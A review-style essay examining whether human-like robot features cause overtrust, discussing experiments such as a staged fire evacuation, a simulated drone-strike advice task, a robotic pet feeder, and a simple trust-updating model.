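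The researchers took one measurement close to reliance, the share of time participants looked away from the road. It should have been higher if people trusted Iris enough to stop supervising the car. In both self-driving cars it was below 3%, which left too little variation to compare the groups. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the human-like features made anyone less watchful. A drive of a few minutes, with sensors attached and an experimenter present, may be too short for people to become careless.

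Participants also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash when the car was Iris (d = 0.44). This was fairly reasonable, since the other driver had caused the crash. People might be just as lenient when the car itself caused the crash, which would be more worrying, but Waytz and colleagues note that their design could not test this.

The purpose of the research helps explain these choices. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that a General Motors grant supported the work and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to hand over control. That worry is about too little trust, so researchers who design an experiment around it have no particular need to find out when people trust the car too much.

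### The same voices from a speaker and a robot

A larger experiment found no effect on trust. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) recruited 800 people online and showed each a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto helping a customer plan a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with glowing eyes and mouth. It spoke in one of four voices: a real human voice, a modern AI-generated voice, an older text-to-speech voice, or the human voice distorted to sound robotic. A separate group of 216 had already confirmed that the voices differed in how lifelike they sounded.

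After the video, participants rated Otto on two trust questionnaires, one covering competence, goodwill and integrity, as if it were a person, and the other covering functionality, helpfulness and reliability, as if it were a tool. Haresamudram and colleagues based their main conclusions on only three of the voices because 32 people complained that the fourth, a distorted voice, was unclear, weird or unpleasant.

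Neither the body nor the voice made a significant difference on either questionnaire. With about 590 remaining participants, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect on trust as large as Roesler and colleagues' average, and it had roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 between the two bodies. However, the effect of voice on trust in Otto as a tool only narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.051, so this result is not proof that voice has no effect.

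The robot's body did not raise trust, but it did not make Otto seem more human either. Participants rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot. The comparison of bodies therefore provides little evidence about whether a body that does make Otto seem more human would raise trust. The comparison of voices is a better test, because the two more lifelike voices clearly made Otto seem more human than the text-to-speech voice did. Those voices did not clearly raise trust.

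There may also have been little room for trust to rise. Otto succeeded at everything in the video, and the typical rating was 6 out of 7 in six of the eight groups. When people have just watched an assistant do its job without a mistake, they may base their trust on its performance, so its voice makes little difference. Human-like features could matter more when people know less about what a machine can do. Overtrust often concerns tasks a person has never seen the robot attempt, which would fit this explanation, but this experiment did not vary how much people knew.

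### Mixed results since 2023

Newer research on AI systems in general is also unsettled. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, five of which concerned anthropomorphism. Most of the systems were simulations or conversational programs, so the findings apply only indirectly to robots. One of the experiments found that human-like explanations did not raise trust more than other explanations. In another, presenting an adviser as human affected whether people accepted its advice, but only after the researchers accounted for how competent the adviser seemed.

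In the clearest positive result, people who already used a virtual assistant had more faith in its integrity if they saw it as more human-like. As with Reani and colleagues' chatbot, this is a correlation between two opinions held by the same person, and either could have influenced the other.

In one of the five studies, warmth raised trust in a human-like chatbot more than competence did, while competence mattered more for a machine-like one. Christoforakos and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Pepper, where people who found the robot more human-like gave less weight to its competence. This is more troubling than a simple rise in trust, because a person who judges a machine by its warmth may not notice that it is bad at its job. Two studies with different machines and measures are not enough to establish the pattern, but it is worth testing directly with a robot that is friendly and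 often wrong.

### Faces that are too human

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley, the idea that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human and their liking turns into revulsion, and that they like it again only as the likeness becomes complete. Xu and colleagues note that researchers are still testing the idea. If it is right, and if trust follows liking, making a robot more human-like could raise or lower trust, depending on how human-like it already is.

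Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, surveyed 74 people online about the Canbot U03, a small robot with a screen for a face. They edited photographs of it to show different expressions, colours and features, including human eyes, and asked whether people would trust each version. Respondents found a cartoon face more trustworthy than a human one, which the researchers connect to the uncanny valley.

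The survey is small, and nobody in it met the robot or had anything to lose by trusting it. Each person also judged a series of pictures, so earlier pictures may have influenced later answers. People may also have disliked the mismatch between the human eyes and the toy-like plastic head they were pasted onto more than the human-likeness itself. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an on-screen character more when its face and voice matched, for example when both were machine-like. But in one experiment reviewed by Abramson and colleagues, a mismatch between voice and appearance had no effect on trusting behaviour.

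Haresamudram and colleagues describe a study that gives some further support to the idea that people trust moderately human-like designs most. It compared on-screen assistants for a self-driving car, and people rated a part-mechanical, part-human figure as the most trustworthy, ahead of a fully human one. This would mean that the most lifelike robots are not necessarily the most likely to be overtrusted. Unease might make people cautious around an android but not around a robot with a pleasant cartoon face. However, nobody in these studies relied on a robot that failed, so the studies don't test this idea.

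### Higher trust and excessive trust

A study can show that human-likeness causes overtrust only if it varies the human-like feature, holds the robot's ability constant, and measures reliance when the robot is wrong or unable to do the task. Most of the experiments above vary the feature. Those by Waytz and colleagues and by Haresamudram and colleagues also come close to holding ability constant, because their machines did the same things whatever they looked or sounded like.

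These studies do not meet the third requirement. Iris drove competently until another car hit it, and Otto made no mistakes. Participants had no bad advice to reject, so their trust could rise without leading to a visible error. The wider literature has the same gap. Hancock and colleagues found in 2011 that researchers measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people once, after an interaction. Of the 33 newer studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 still relied on self-report alone and only seven included any measure of behaviour.

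A defender of the anthropomorphic explanation could reply that the existing evidence is already enough. Roesler and colleagues found that human-like features make robots seem more intelligent without reliably improving performance. The defender would argue that if people's opinion of a robot rises while the robot stays the same, their opinion must no longer match the facts and is therefore miscalibrated.

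People must be misjudging at least one of the two robots, but it might be the plain one, as with the talking and silent versions of Pepper. Suppose a robot can pick up 12 of 20 objects. People who see it without a face expect it to pick up eight, and those who see it with a face expect 12. The face has raised the estimate by half and made it accurate. If the two groups had expected 12 and 16 instead, the face would have caused an overestimate. A questionnaire about intelligence could show the same gain in both cases, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any number of objects.

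The figure for task performance can't fill this gap, because performance depends on the person and the difficulty of the work as well as on the robot. A capable robot may add nothing to an easy task. The averages for intelligence and performance also come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that the same people rated a robot as more intelligent but performed no better with it. The effect on performance was 0.26 and inconsistent, which is not evidence that performance stayed the same.

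The reply would be much stronger if researchers asked people for checkable predictions, such as how many objects the robot will pick up or how often its directions will be right. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues called for comparisons between people's perceptions of robots and the robots' real capabilities. But even an inflated prediction would not show how people will act, because beliefs and behaviour can diverge, as they did among Skitka's students.

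## Following a robot that is wrong

In experiments that record what people do instead of asking how much they trust a robot, many participants have followed bad guidance. In the best known, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants in a staged building fire went where a robot pointed, although half of them had seen it guide badly minutes before. This is strong evidence that people rely on unreliable robots, but much weaker evidence that they do so because the robots seem human.

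### A staged fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment on volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know what the researchers were studying. Each volunteer first followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It guided some volunteers well, but with others it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

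In the conference room, with the door closed, the volunteers completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs and was in another direction.

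All 26 followed the robot. The researchers then tested worse failures on a few more people. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

R&D World quotes Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so of the 16 in the follow-up runs, 11 followed, two waited and three left. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) count one fewer departure in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, reporting that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it. On either count, only a few people saw each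 of the worst failures.

The main experiment also can't show whether the earlier failure made any difference, because nobody in either group refused. Even if one in ten people would refuse after seeing the robot get lost, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about a quarter of the time.

It is also not obvious that following the robot was a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in by, so turning away from it may have looked sensible. But they had no good reason to rely on this particular robot. The dark room tests over-reliance better because the robot's direction there was plainly wrong, and some people did refuse to follow it.

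### Virtual evacuations

The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot after a failure, because many had done so in their computer simulations. In an early simulation, described in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard put 15 students in a virtual shopping mall, where a fire broke out and a robot led the way to one of three exits. Each student went through six fires. All followed the robot at least twice, but only five followed it every time. Four said they stopped trusting the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit for a more distant one. Six said they followed it until they understood the building, then took whichever way seemed fastest.

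In a larger set of experiments, described in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), people chose whether to use a robot guide in one virtual maze and then again in a second. In one version, they earned a bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine a fire that would kill them if they took too long. After poor guidance, 53% of participants in the bonus version and 50% in the fire version reported less trust in the robot.

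People's use of the robot did not always fall as much as their stated trust in it. Wagner and colleagues report that in the emergency version, a single failure cut the number of people who chose the robot by 50%, about as much as trust fell. In the bonus version, it cut the number by only 30%. Some people who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than having no guide.

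The simulation most like the staged fire in the real building was set in an office and had nearly the same sequence of events, but the opposite outcome. The robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room, an emergency followed, and the robot came back and offered to help. Far fewer people accepted than when it had gone straight to the room.

The physical setting is one possible reason, since real smoke and a real alarm may leave people less able to think about a robot's record. The experiments also presented the choice differently. In the mazes and the virtual office, people had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, which gave them an occasion to consider how well it had done last time. In the building, nobody asked the volunteers whether they wanted help, and the robot was already pointing when they opened the door.

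In a later simulation, people could follow either a robot or a crowd. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a virtual office where the robot first led people to a meeting room, making a figure of eight around some cubicles on the way. When the emergency began, the robot pointed right while a crowd of animated characters ran left. The two exits were equally far away. When the robot gave no message, about 12% of people followed it and 78% followed the crowd.

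Nayyar and colleagues then had the robot invite people to follow it, with or without a reason, testing each message on about 60 people.

| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages reliably raised the share of people who followed the robot above the figure for no message, which came from an earlier experiment in the same virtual office. The most persuasive reason was slightly false, since the robot's exit was no closer than the other one. People accepted it even though the robot had just taken them on a pointless detour. Still, 44% is far below the 93% who stayed with the robot in the real building after it had failed. The crowd in the virtual office may account for much of that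 gap, because the volunteers in the smoke-filled building had no crowd to follow.

### A robot that looked like emergency equipment

The evacuation robot was not very human-like. Georgia Tech Research Institute's description mentions a label, lights, and arms used as pointers, but no face or voice. In the virtual mall, one of Robinette and Howard's designs was a sign as tall as an adult, with red stripes and a fire department logo to make it resemble a fire engine. One student thought it looked like a candy cane. The other design was a white cylinder with an arrow on top, which another student compared to a trash can.

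A volunteer may have assumed that the robot knew where the fire was and had come back to help. But everyone in the staged fire met the same robot, so the experiment cannot show whether its arms guided people any better than a lit arrow would have.

The label "Emergency Guide Robot" is at least as plausible a cause as the arms. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure, and the label explicitly presented it as a guide to the way out. A fire warden's jacket identifies a person as a guide in the same way, but an exit sign also directs people to the way out, and nobody mistakes it for a person.

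### Random advice about whom to kill

The experiment that comes closest to passing the three-part test for the causal claim simulated a drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

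The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, regardless of which answer was right, so its opinion was no help in choosing one. Participants did not know this, although the robot told them it could make mistakes. Nobody told them which of their answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid that was either in the room or projected onto a screen. They changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, not much better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often they deferred to it.

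The second experiment varied how human-like the robot was. Online, 423 people each worked with one of three on-screen robots: the same humanoid, a machine with cameras that spoke the same lines in the same voice, or that machine showing its opinions in a text box. They then rated their robot on five-point scales.

| Robot | Rated human-likeness | Rated intelligence | Answers changed after it disagreed |
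|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talks and gestures | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Machine that talks | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| Machine with a text box | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

This design meets most of the test's requirements. The researchers varied the human-like features and assigned people to a robot at random. All three robots were equally unable to do the task, so people who gave way to them were relying on an ability the robots did not have. The percentages are not a pure measure of over-reliance, because they include cases where the robot disagreed and happened to be right. People gave way somewhat less often when their first answer had been correct.

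Human-likeness appears to explain very little of the effect. The gap between the humanoid and the text box was 2.8 percentage points. Of every 24 answers that people changed for the humanoid, they would have changed about 23 for the text box too. The human-like body seems to have added nothing, since people changed slightly more answers for the talking machine without one.

Even the 2.8-point difference is uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues report that it was statistically significant in their regression model, but its coefficient is negative, which would normally mean that the humanoid's disagreement had less influence. They do not explain the negative sign. The percentages are a safer guide. Treating every decision as independent gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, and the true margin is wider because each person made several decisions. The effect could therefore be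 zero, or seven points or more.

The experiment may also understate the effect of human-like features. The text-box machine explained the task in a human voice at the start, so every group met a robot with at least one human-like feature. Participants also rated the three robots as similarly human, with only 0.31 points between the highest and lowest ratings. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people may expect a plain machine to be good at recognising images. A face might matter more if the robot had to judge someone's intentions.

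Participants seem to have changed their answers because they believed the robot was good at the task. They rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often. This would have been sensible if the robot had been better than they were. They also had little chance of finding out that it wasn't. The average participant was right 65% of the time, so even a perfect robot would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, compared with six for this one.

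However, people rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it capable to justify having listened to it. Similarly, when Wagner and colleagues asked people after the staged fire whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they had, which suggests that they inferred their trust from what they had done.

### Odd requests

People sometimes do what a robot asks even when no belief about its ability could justify the request. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, in which people carried out a robot's odd request even if it had made errors earlier. They also cite Bainbridge and colleagues, who found that people would throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so over a video link. Physical presence made no difference in Holbrook and colleagues'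 first experiment. One difference between the studies is that Holbrook's drone robot offered an opinion, while Bainbridge's robot gave an order, which may be harder to ignore face to face.

In another study, a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. When the researchers disguised it as a food delivery robot, people who were alone let it in about 80% of the time. Fifteen participants identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

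Those 13 people did not act out of confidence in the robot. Also, a request, unlike a recommendation, has no right answer to compare with what the person did. These studies show that people comply with robots, sometimes against their own judgement, but they can't show that anyone overestimated what a robot could do.

### A disputed medicine time

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a Furhat robot acting as a family's health assistant. The robot says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers that the medicine is due at 5 p.m. Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

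Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's. Wang and colleagues describe this as a tendency toward overtrust, but the video doesn't establish which time was right. Participants were also comparing the robot's record with a fictional stranger's memory, and many people would trust a written schedule over that, though they might be slower to doubt their own memory.

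Of the 63 participants who thought the conflict came from a mistake by the user, 87% followed the robot, which is consistent with that explanation whether or not it was right. But 35 others thought the robot was the most likely cause, and 16 of them still took the medicine at the time it gave. Another 35 thought someone else had changed the robot's information, and 12 of them also followed it. Some of these 28 had a reason to follow the robot, because the causes they named included an update to the settings, which could have been correct. The rest acted on information they suspected was wrong.

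The researchers varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable version greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured. Sociability had no significant effect on decisions or trust, although in the published counts 74% of people followed the sociable robot and 62% followed the other one. Chance could produce a 12-point gap in a sample this size, but the gap is four times as large as the one Holbrook and colleagues found. The study is too small to show whether sociability matters.

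They also varied whether the robot explained itself. When it gave details of how the schedule had changed, 22% of participants blamed the user's memory, compared with 50% when it gave none. The explanation apparently changed what participants believed about the conflict, but it had no reliable effect on whether they followed the robot.

### Other reasons to comply

People in an experiment may follow a robot because they think the experimenter wants them to. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists this among the possible explanations that the evacuation researchers raised. It could apply to the staged fire, since the session had begun with instructions to follow the robot. Some volunteers followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken, but they could have taken its reappearance in the smoke as part of the plan. Stronger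 evidence against this explanation is that a few people refused when the robot's directions became absurd, so the wish to cooperate had limits. That wish may still explain much of the compliance before that point.

The objection that some volunteers did not believe they were in danger is harder to answer. According to Wagner and colleagues, several volunteers dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who thinks the fire is fake accepts no risk by following a robot, and so does not overtrust it. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the situation realistic. But because nearly everyone followed it, the results could not show much difference between people who believed in the danger and people who did not. Ethics rules also prevent researchers from making the danger real.

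The volunteers' youth, which the researchers also mention, is a weaker explanation because the people who gave up on the robot in the virtual mall were students too.

If the volunteers followed the robot out of politeness, they were treating it as a social being. Its human-likeness would then have influenced them through manners rather than through an inflated belief in its ability. The drone experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. The talking robots said when they disagreed with a person's choice and thanked people who changed their minds, while the text-box machine did neither. If politeness were the main reason people gave way, the experiment should have found a wider gap between the two. However, politeness may matter more in a corridor than on a website.

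Other volunteers may not have made a choice. Many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress narrows attention to the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot pointed to. They accept that this might not count as trust, because their definition of trust requires people to realise they have an alternative. If this explanation is right, the robot's brightness and position mattered more than anything these volunteers believed about it.

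The participants may also have noticed the robot's failure without taking it as a warning. Most recognised the mistake, according to Wagner and colleagues. But the robot did eventually reach the conference room, and a poor route to a meeting is weak evidence of whether a robot can find the fire exits. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss. Some kinds of failure reduced their confidence much less than others, and they mistook some of the robot's failures for successes.

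Automation bias can explain the widest range of these results. It predicts that people will follow a machine that doesn't look human, as they did in the smoke experiment, and that a text box will be nearly as persuasive as a humanoid robot. Skitka's students followed a plain text aid's wrong directives about as often as Holbrook and colleagues' participants deferred to the text box, although the tasks and measures differ.

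Automation bias is a name for a tendency and doesn't explain why people abandoned a faulty robot on a screen but followed one in a hallway. Stress, the lack of other guides and the absence of an explicit choice may explain the difference, but no experiment described here separates their effects.

### Repeating the staged fire

The evacuation result comes from one research group, which tested 42 people in one building. Nayyar and colleagues planned to follow up their simulations with real evacuations and had built several robots for them, but postponed the work because of the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2022, this line of research had turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls physical evacuation experiments "daunting", partly because the emergency has to seem real. The summary of Wagner's 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot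 Trust During Emergencies*, repeats the conclusion that people tend to overtrust robots in stressful evacuations.

Wagner took part in nearly all of this work, including the drone experiments, so the papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A repeat by an unconnected team would be more useful than another simulation. It would also need to vary the guide, for example by having a humanoid, a robot with arrows and a lit sign on wheels each point to the same blocked room. About 30 people per guide would be enough to detect a large effect, such as 90% following the humanoid and 60% the sign. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the drone experiment would take about 4,500 people per guide if each person made one decision, which is far too many for a staged fire.

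## How trust changes as a robot succeeds and fails

People who use a robot every day have far more chances to learn its limits than volunteers who follow one through smoke for a few minutes. Experience corrects trust when people can see the results. Kalluri cites work by Desai and colleagues in which, within about 20 interactions, operators' trust came to match the reliability they observed, although this depended on how clear the feedback was. But people who trust a robot tend to look for less feedback.

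### How success hides later errors

When a robot does its job, its user trusts it more and checks its work less often. She then misses some of its errors, so its record looks better than it is, and her trust rises again. For example, an owner who inspects every load of dishes a robot puts away will find a chipped plate that day, but one who has stopped looking may find it weeks later and not connect it with the robot.

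Experience can also mislead people when nothing is hidden from them. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, point out that engineers design and test a system for ordinary conditions, so its users mostly see it succeed. Their trust grows until they use it in conditions it can't handle. They describe a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car because he was not watching the traffic and assumed that the Tesla would recognise dangers. A driver in his position may have seen every earlier journey go well, but success in easy conditions is weak evidence of how the car will perform in hard ones.

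### An updating rule

A simple rule can describe how trust responds to results. Suppose that a person's trust is the success rate she expects from the robot. After each week, it moves a fixed fraction, k, of the way toward the success rate she observed:

new trust = old trust + k × (observed success rate − old trust)

If k is 0.5, each week closes half of the gap. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) proposes a related model, in which people compare a machine's performance with their expectations, then adjust those expectations. In that model, however, trust is a person's confidence in their own predictions, so an error they expected reduces trust less than one that surprised them.

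In a hypothetical example, a robot succeeds at 80% of its tasks, and its user initially expects 60%. The less she trusts it, the more she checks. The percentage of tasks she checks is 100 minus her trust percentage, so she checks 40% in the first week. She assumes the unchecked tasks went well. She therefore sees failures in only 8% of all tasks (40% of the 20% that fail) and observes a success rate of 92%. With k at 0.5, her trust moves halfway from 60% to 92%, reaching 76%, so she checks only 24% of tasks the following week.

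| Week | Tasks she checks | Success rate she observes | Her trust afterwards | Her trust if she had checked everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 92% | 76% | 70% |
| 2 | 24% | 95% | 86% | 75% |
| 3 | 14% | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| 4 | 9% | 98% | 95% | 79% |

If she checked everything, her trust would level off at 80%, the robot's true success rate. Because she checks less each week, her trust passes 80% in the second week and keeps rising toward 100%. By the fourth week she misses more than nine in ten of the robot's errors, although the robot has not improved.

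This result depends on her counting unchecked tasks as successes. If she ignored them and chose which tasks to check at random, about 80% of the tasks she checked would be successes, and her trust would still settle near 80%. Checking less would make her estimate noisier but would not push it upward. The loop also depends on errors that people can overlook. If the robot drops a tray, its owner will notice and trust it less even if she wasn't checking, but she may not notice that it has miscounted the stock in a cupboard.

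In Kalluri's simulation, one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it, but total losses were smaller than total gains in every scenario. The simulation's rule also gives recent results the most weight, so a failure late in a session should reduce final trust more than an early one. The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* reports conflicting findings on whether late failures have this larger effect.

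### A pet feeder that fails in the fourth week

Ullrich and colleagues tested whether a run of successes makes people stop checking on a robot. They asked 110 people, mostly students and graduates, to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. People who chose the jungle saw pictures and interesting facts but learned nothing about the cat.

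The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so anyone who went to the jungle on all three days lost the cat.

Before the trip, participants watched a video of the robot preparing food either well or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The researchers measured trust with a 14-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 10, and counted how often people checked.

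| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The cat died in 64 of the 110 cases, or 58%. It died slightly less often for pet owners than for other people (51% against 63%), but chance could explain the difference.

Over the first three weeks, the average participant checked on about eight days out of 21. The robot made no errors in that period, so the study shows only the part of the loop in which trust rises and checking falls. By the time the robot failed, many people were checking too rarely to notice. If everyone had checked at the third week's average rate, on random days, only about 30% would have missed all three failures. The much higher death rate suggests that a cautious minority did most of the checking.

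The video had a large effect on trust at first. Trust scores averaged 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one. A week of successful feeding narrowed the gap, bringing the averages to 7.6 and 6.8. Neither the video nor the reviews reliably changed how often participants checked or how many cats died.

The study had no comparison group with a robot that failed earlier, so some of the decline in checking may have come from boredom with the drive. No real cat was at risk, and participants preferred the jungle. They said they had behaved much as they would in real life, but people may be more willing to risk an imaginary pet than their own.

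Whether all of these people overtrusted the robot is also debatable. Ullrich and colleagues count any use of a machine beyond its real reliability as overtrust, whether the cause is confidence, habit or wishful thinking. They acknowledge the objection that anyone would trust a machine with such a good record. After three weeks without a reported problem, some participants may have made a reasonable judgement and been unlucky. However, checking every other day would have saved the cat no matter when the robot failed, so those who stopped checking altogether were relying on it never to fail for long. All participants used the same feeder, so the study can't show whether human-like features affected their trust.

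### Whether people forgive human-like machines

Human-like features could change how people respond to the errors they see. In *Almost human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an on-screen avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience, and the difference was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. This may be because people expect machines to be consistent but expect humans to make mistakes, so they forgive an adviser that reminds them of a person.

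Resilient trust is useful when a good robot makes a rare mistake. In these experiments, however, the advisers were getting worse, so trust should have fallen. If people trust two advisers equally at first and both decline to the same level, they are more likely to overtrust the one in which they lose less trust.

A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), did not clearly find the effect. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was always right at first and always wrong by the end. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Each participant worked with all four, which may have encouraged people to compare the advisers' accuracy and pay less attention to their form.

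An experiment with a physical robot also found no evidence that people forgive a robot more easily when it is presented as human-like. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) had 51 people solve a puzzle by moving disks between pegs, following instructions from an industrial robot arm. Half read a description of the robot as a colleague named Paul, and the others read about a tool called PR-5. After one wrong instruction, average trust fell from 84.75 to 64.31 out of 100, with no reliable difference between Paul and PR-5. But the study was a weak test of forgiveness because it had fewer participants than planned and those who read about Paul didn't find the robot more human-like.

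Participants believed they understood Paul, the robot with the human-like description, better than PR-5, although the two worked in exactly the same way. On a four-point scale, they rated Paul's transparency at 3.02 on average and PR-5's at 2.59. This was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a human-like description could give people false confidence that they know when a robot will fail.

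People may also forgive a machine more readily if it seems like a junior colleague than if it seems like a senior officer. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) gave 31 people artificial teammates of different military ranks in an air-traffic game. The participants were most lenient toward human-like teammates of low rank.

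### Higher expectations and deeper disappointment

The opposite prediction is that human-like features raise people's expectations, so errors disappoint them more. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which a mechanical-looking robot made errors during a task. People who first had a friendly, getting-to-know-you conversation with the robot ended up trusting it less than people who had not.

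This result is surprising under the updating rule. Suppose people expect a 90% success rate from a friendly robot and 70% from a plain one, and then see both succeed half the time. With k at 0.5, trust in the friendly robot falls by 20 points to 70%, and trust in the plain one falls by 10 points to 60%, so people still trust the friendly robot more. For them to trust it less, they must react more strongly to the same error when the friendly robot makes it, perhaps because they feel it let them down.

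Trust in the pet feeder followed a similar pattern. People who had read enthusiastic reviews started with slightly more trust than those who had read disappointed ones (5.3 against 4.7), but finished with less (2.98 against 3.87). This supports the idea that high expectations can lead to lower trust later, but not the claim that a human-like design creates those expectations, because the reviews did not make the feeder more human-like.

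Carter and colleagues predict that a human-like appearance makes little lasting difference, because any inflated expectations soon fade with experience. They analysed data from 93 students who identified ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was right half the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each ship. It appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens, and it spoke in a monotone, with random changes of tone, or with a rising tone that marked the wrong part of its advice.

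The researchers measured how well people separated good advice from bad using d′, a statistic that rises as people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Scores were 3.06 with the humanoid and 2.87 with the lens, with moderate evidence of no real difference. However, participants rated the two as equally human-like, which limits what this comparison can show. The voices provide a better test because participants found random changes of tone more human-like than the monotone. Their scores were only 2.16 with the random tone, against 2.06 with the monotone. Scores with the informative tone were 4.54, which is unsurprising because it indicated which answers to reject.

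The two predictions may apply in different situations. People could forgive a human-like adviser that slowly gets worse but feel let down by a friendly robot that fails soon after a promising introduction. No study described here compares gradual decline with sudden failure while varying human-likeness. In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) report that people trusted a customer-service chatbot less after a conversation broke down but did not carry that distrust into the next task. The results cast doubt on whether human-likeness affected trust.

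### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is what a robot does after an error to regain trust. According to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, an apology can include regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise, and a request for forgiveness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the usual theory, in which apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations work by informing people, but notes that experiments have had mixed results.

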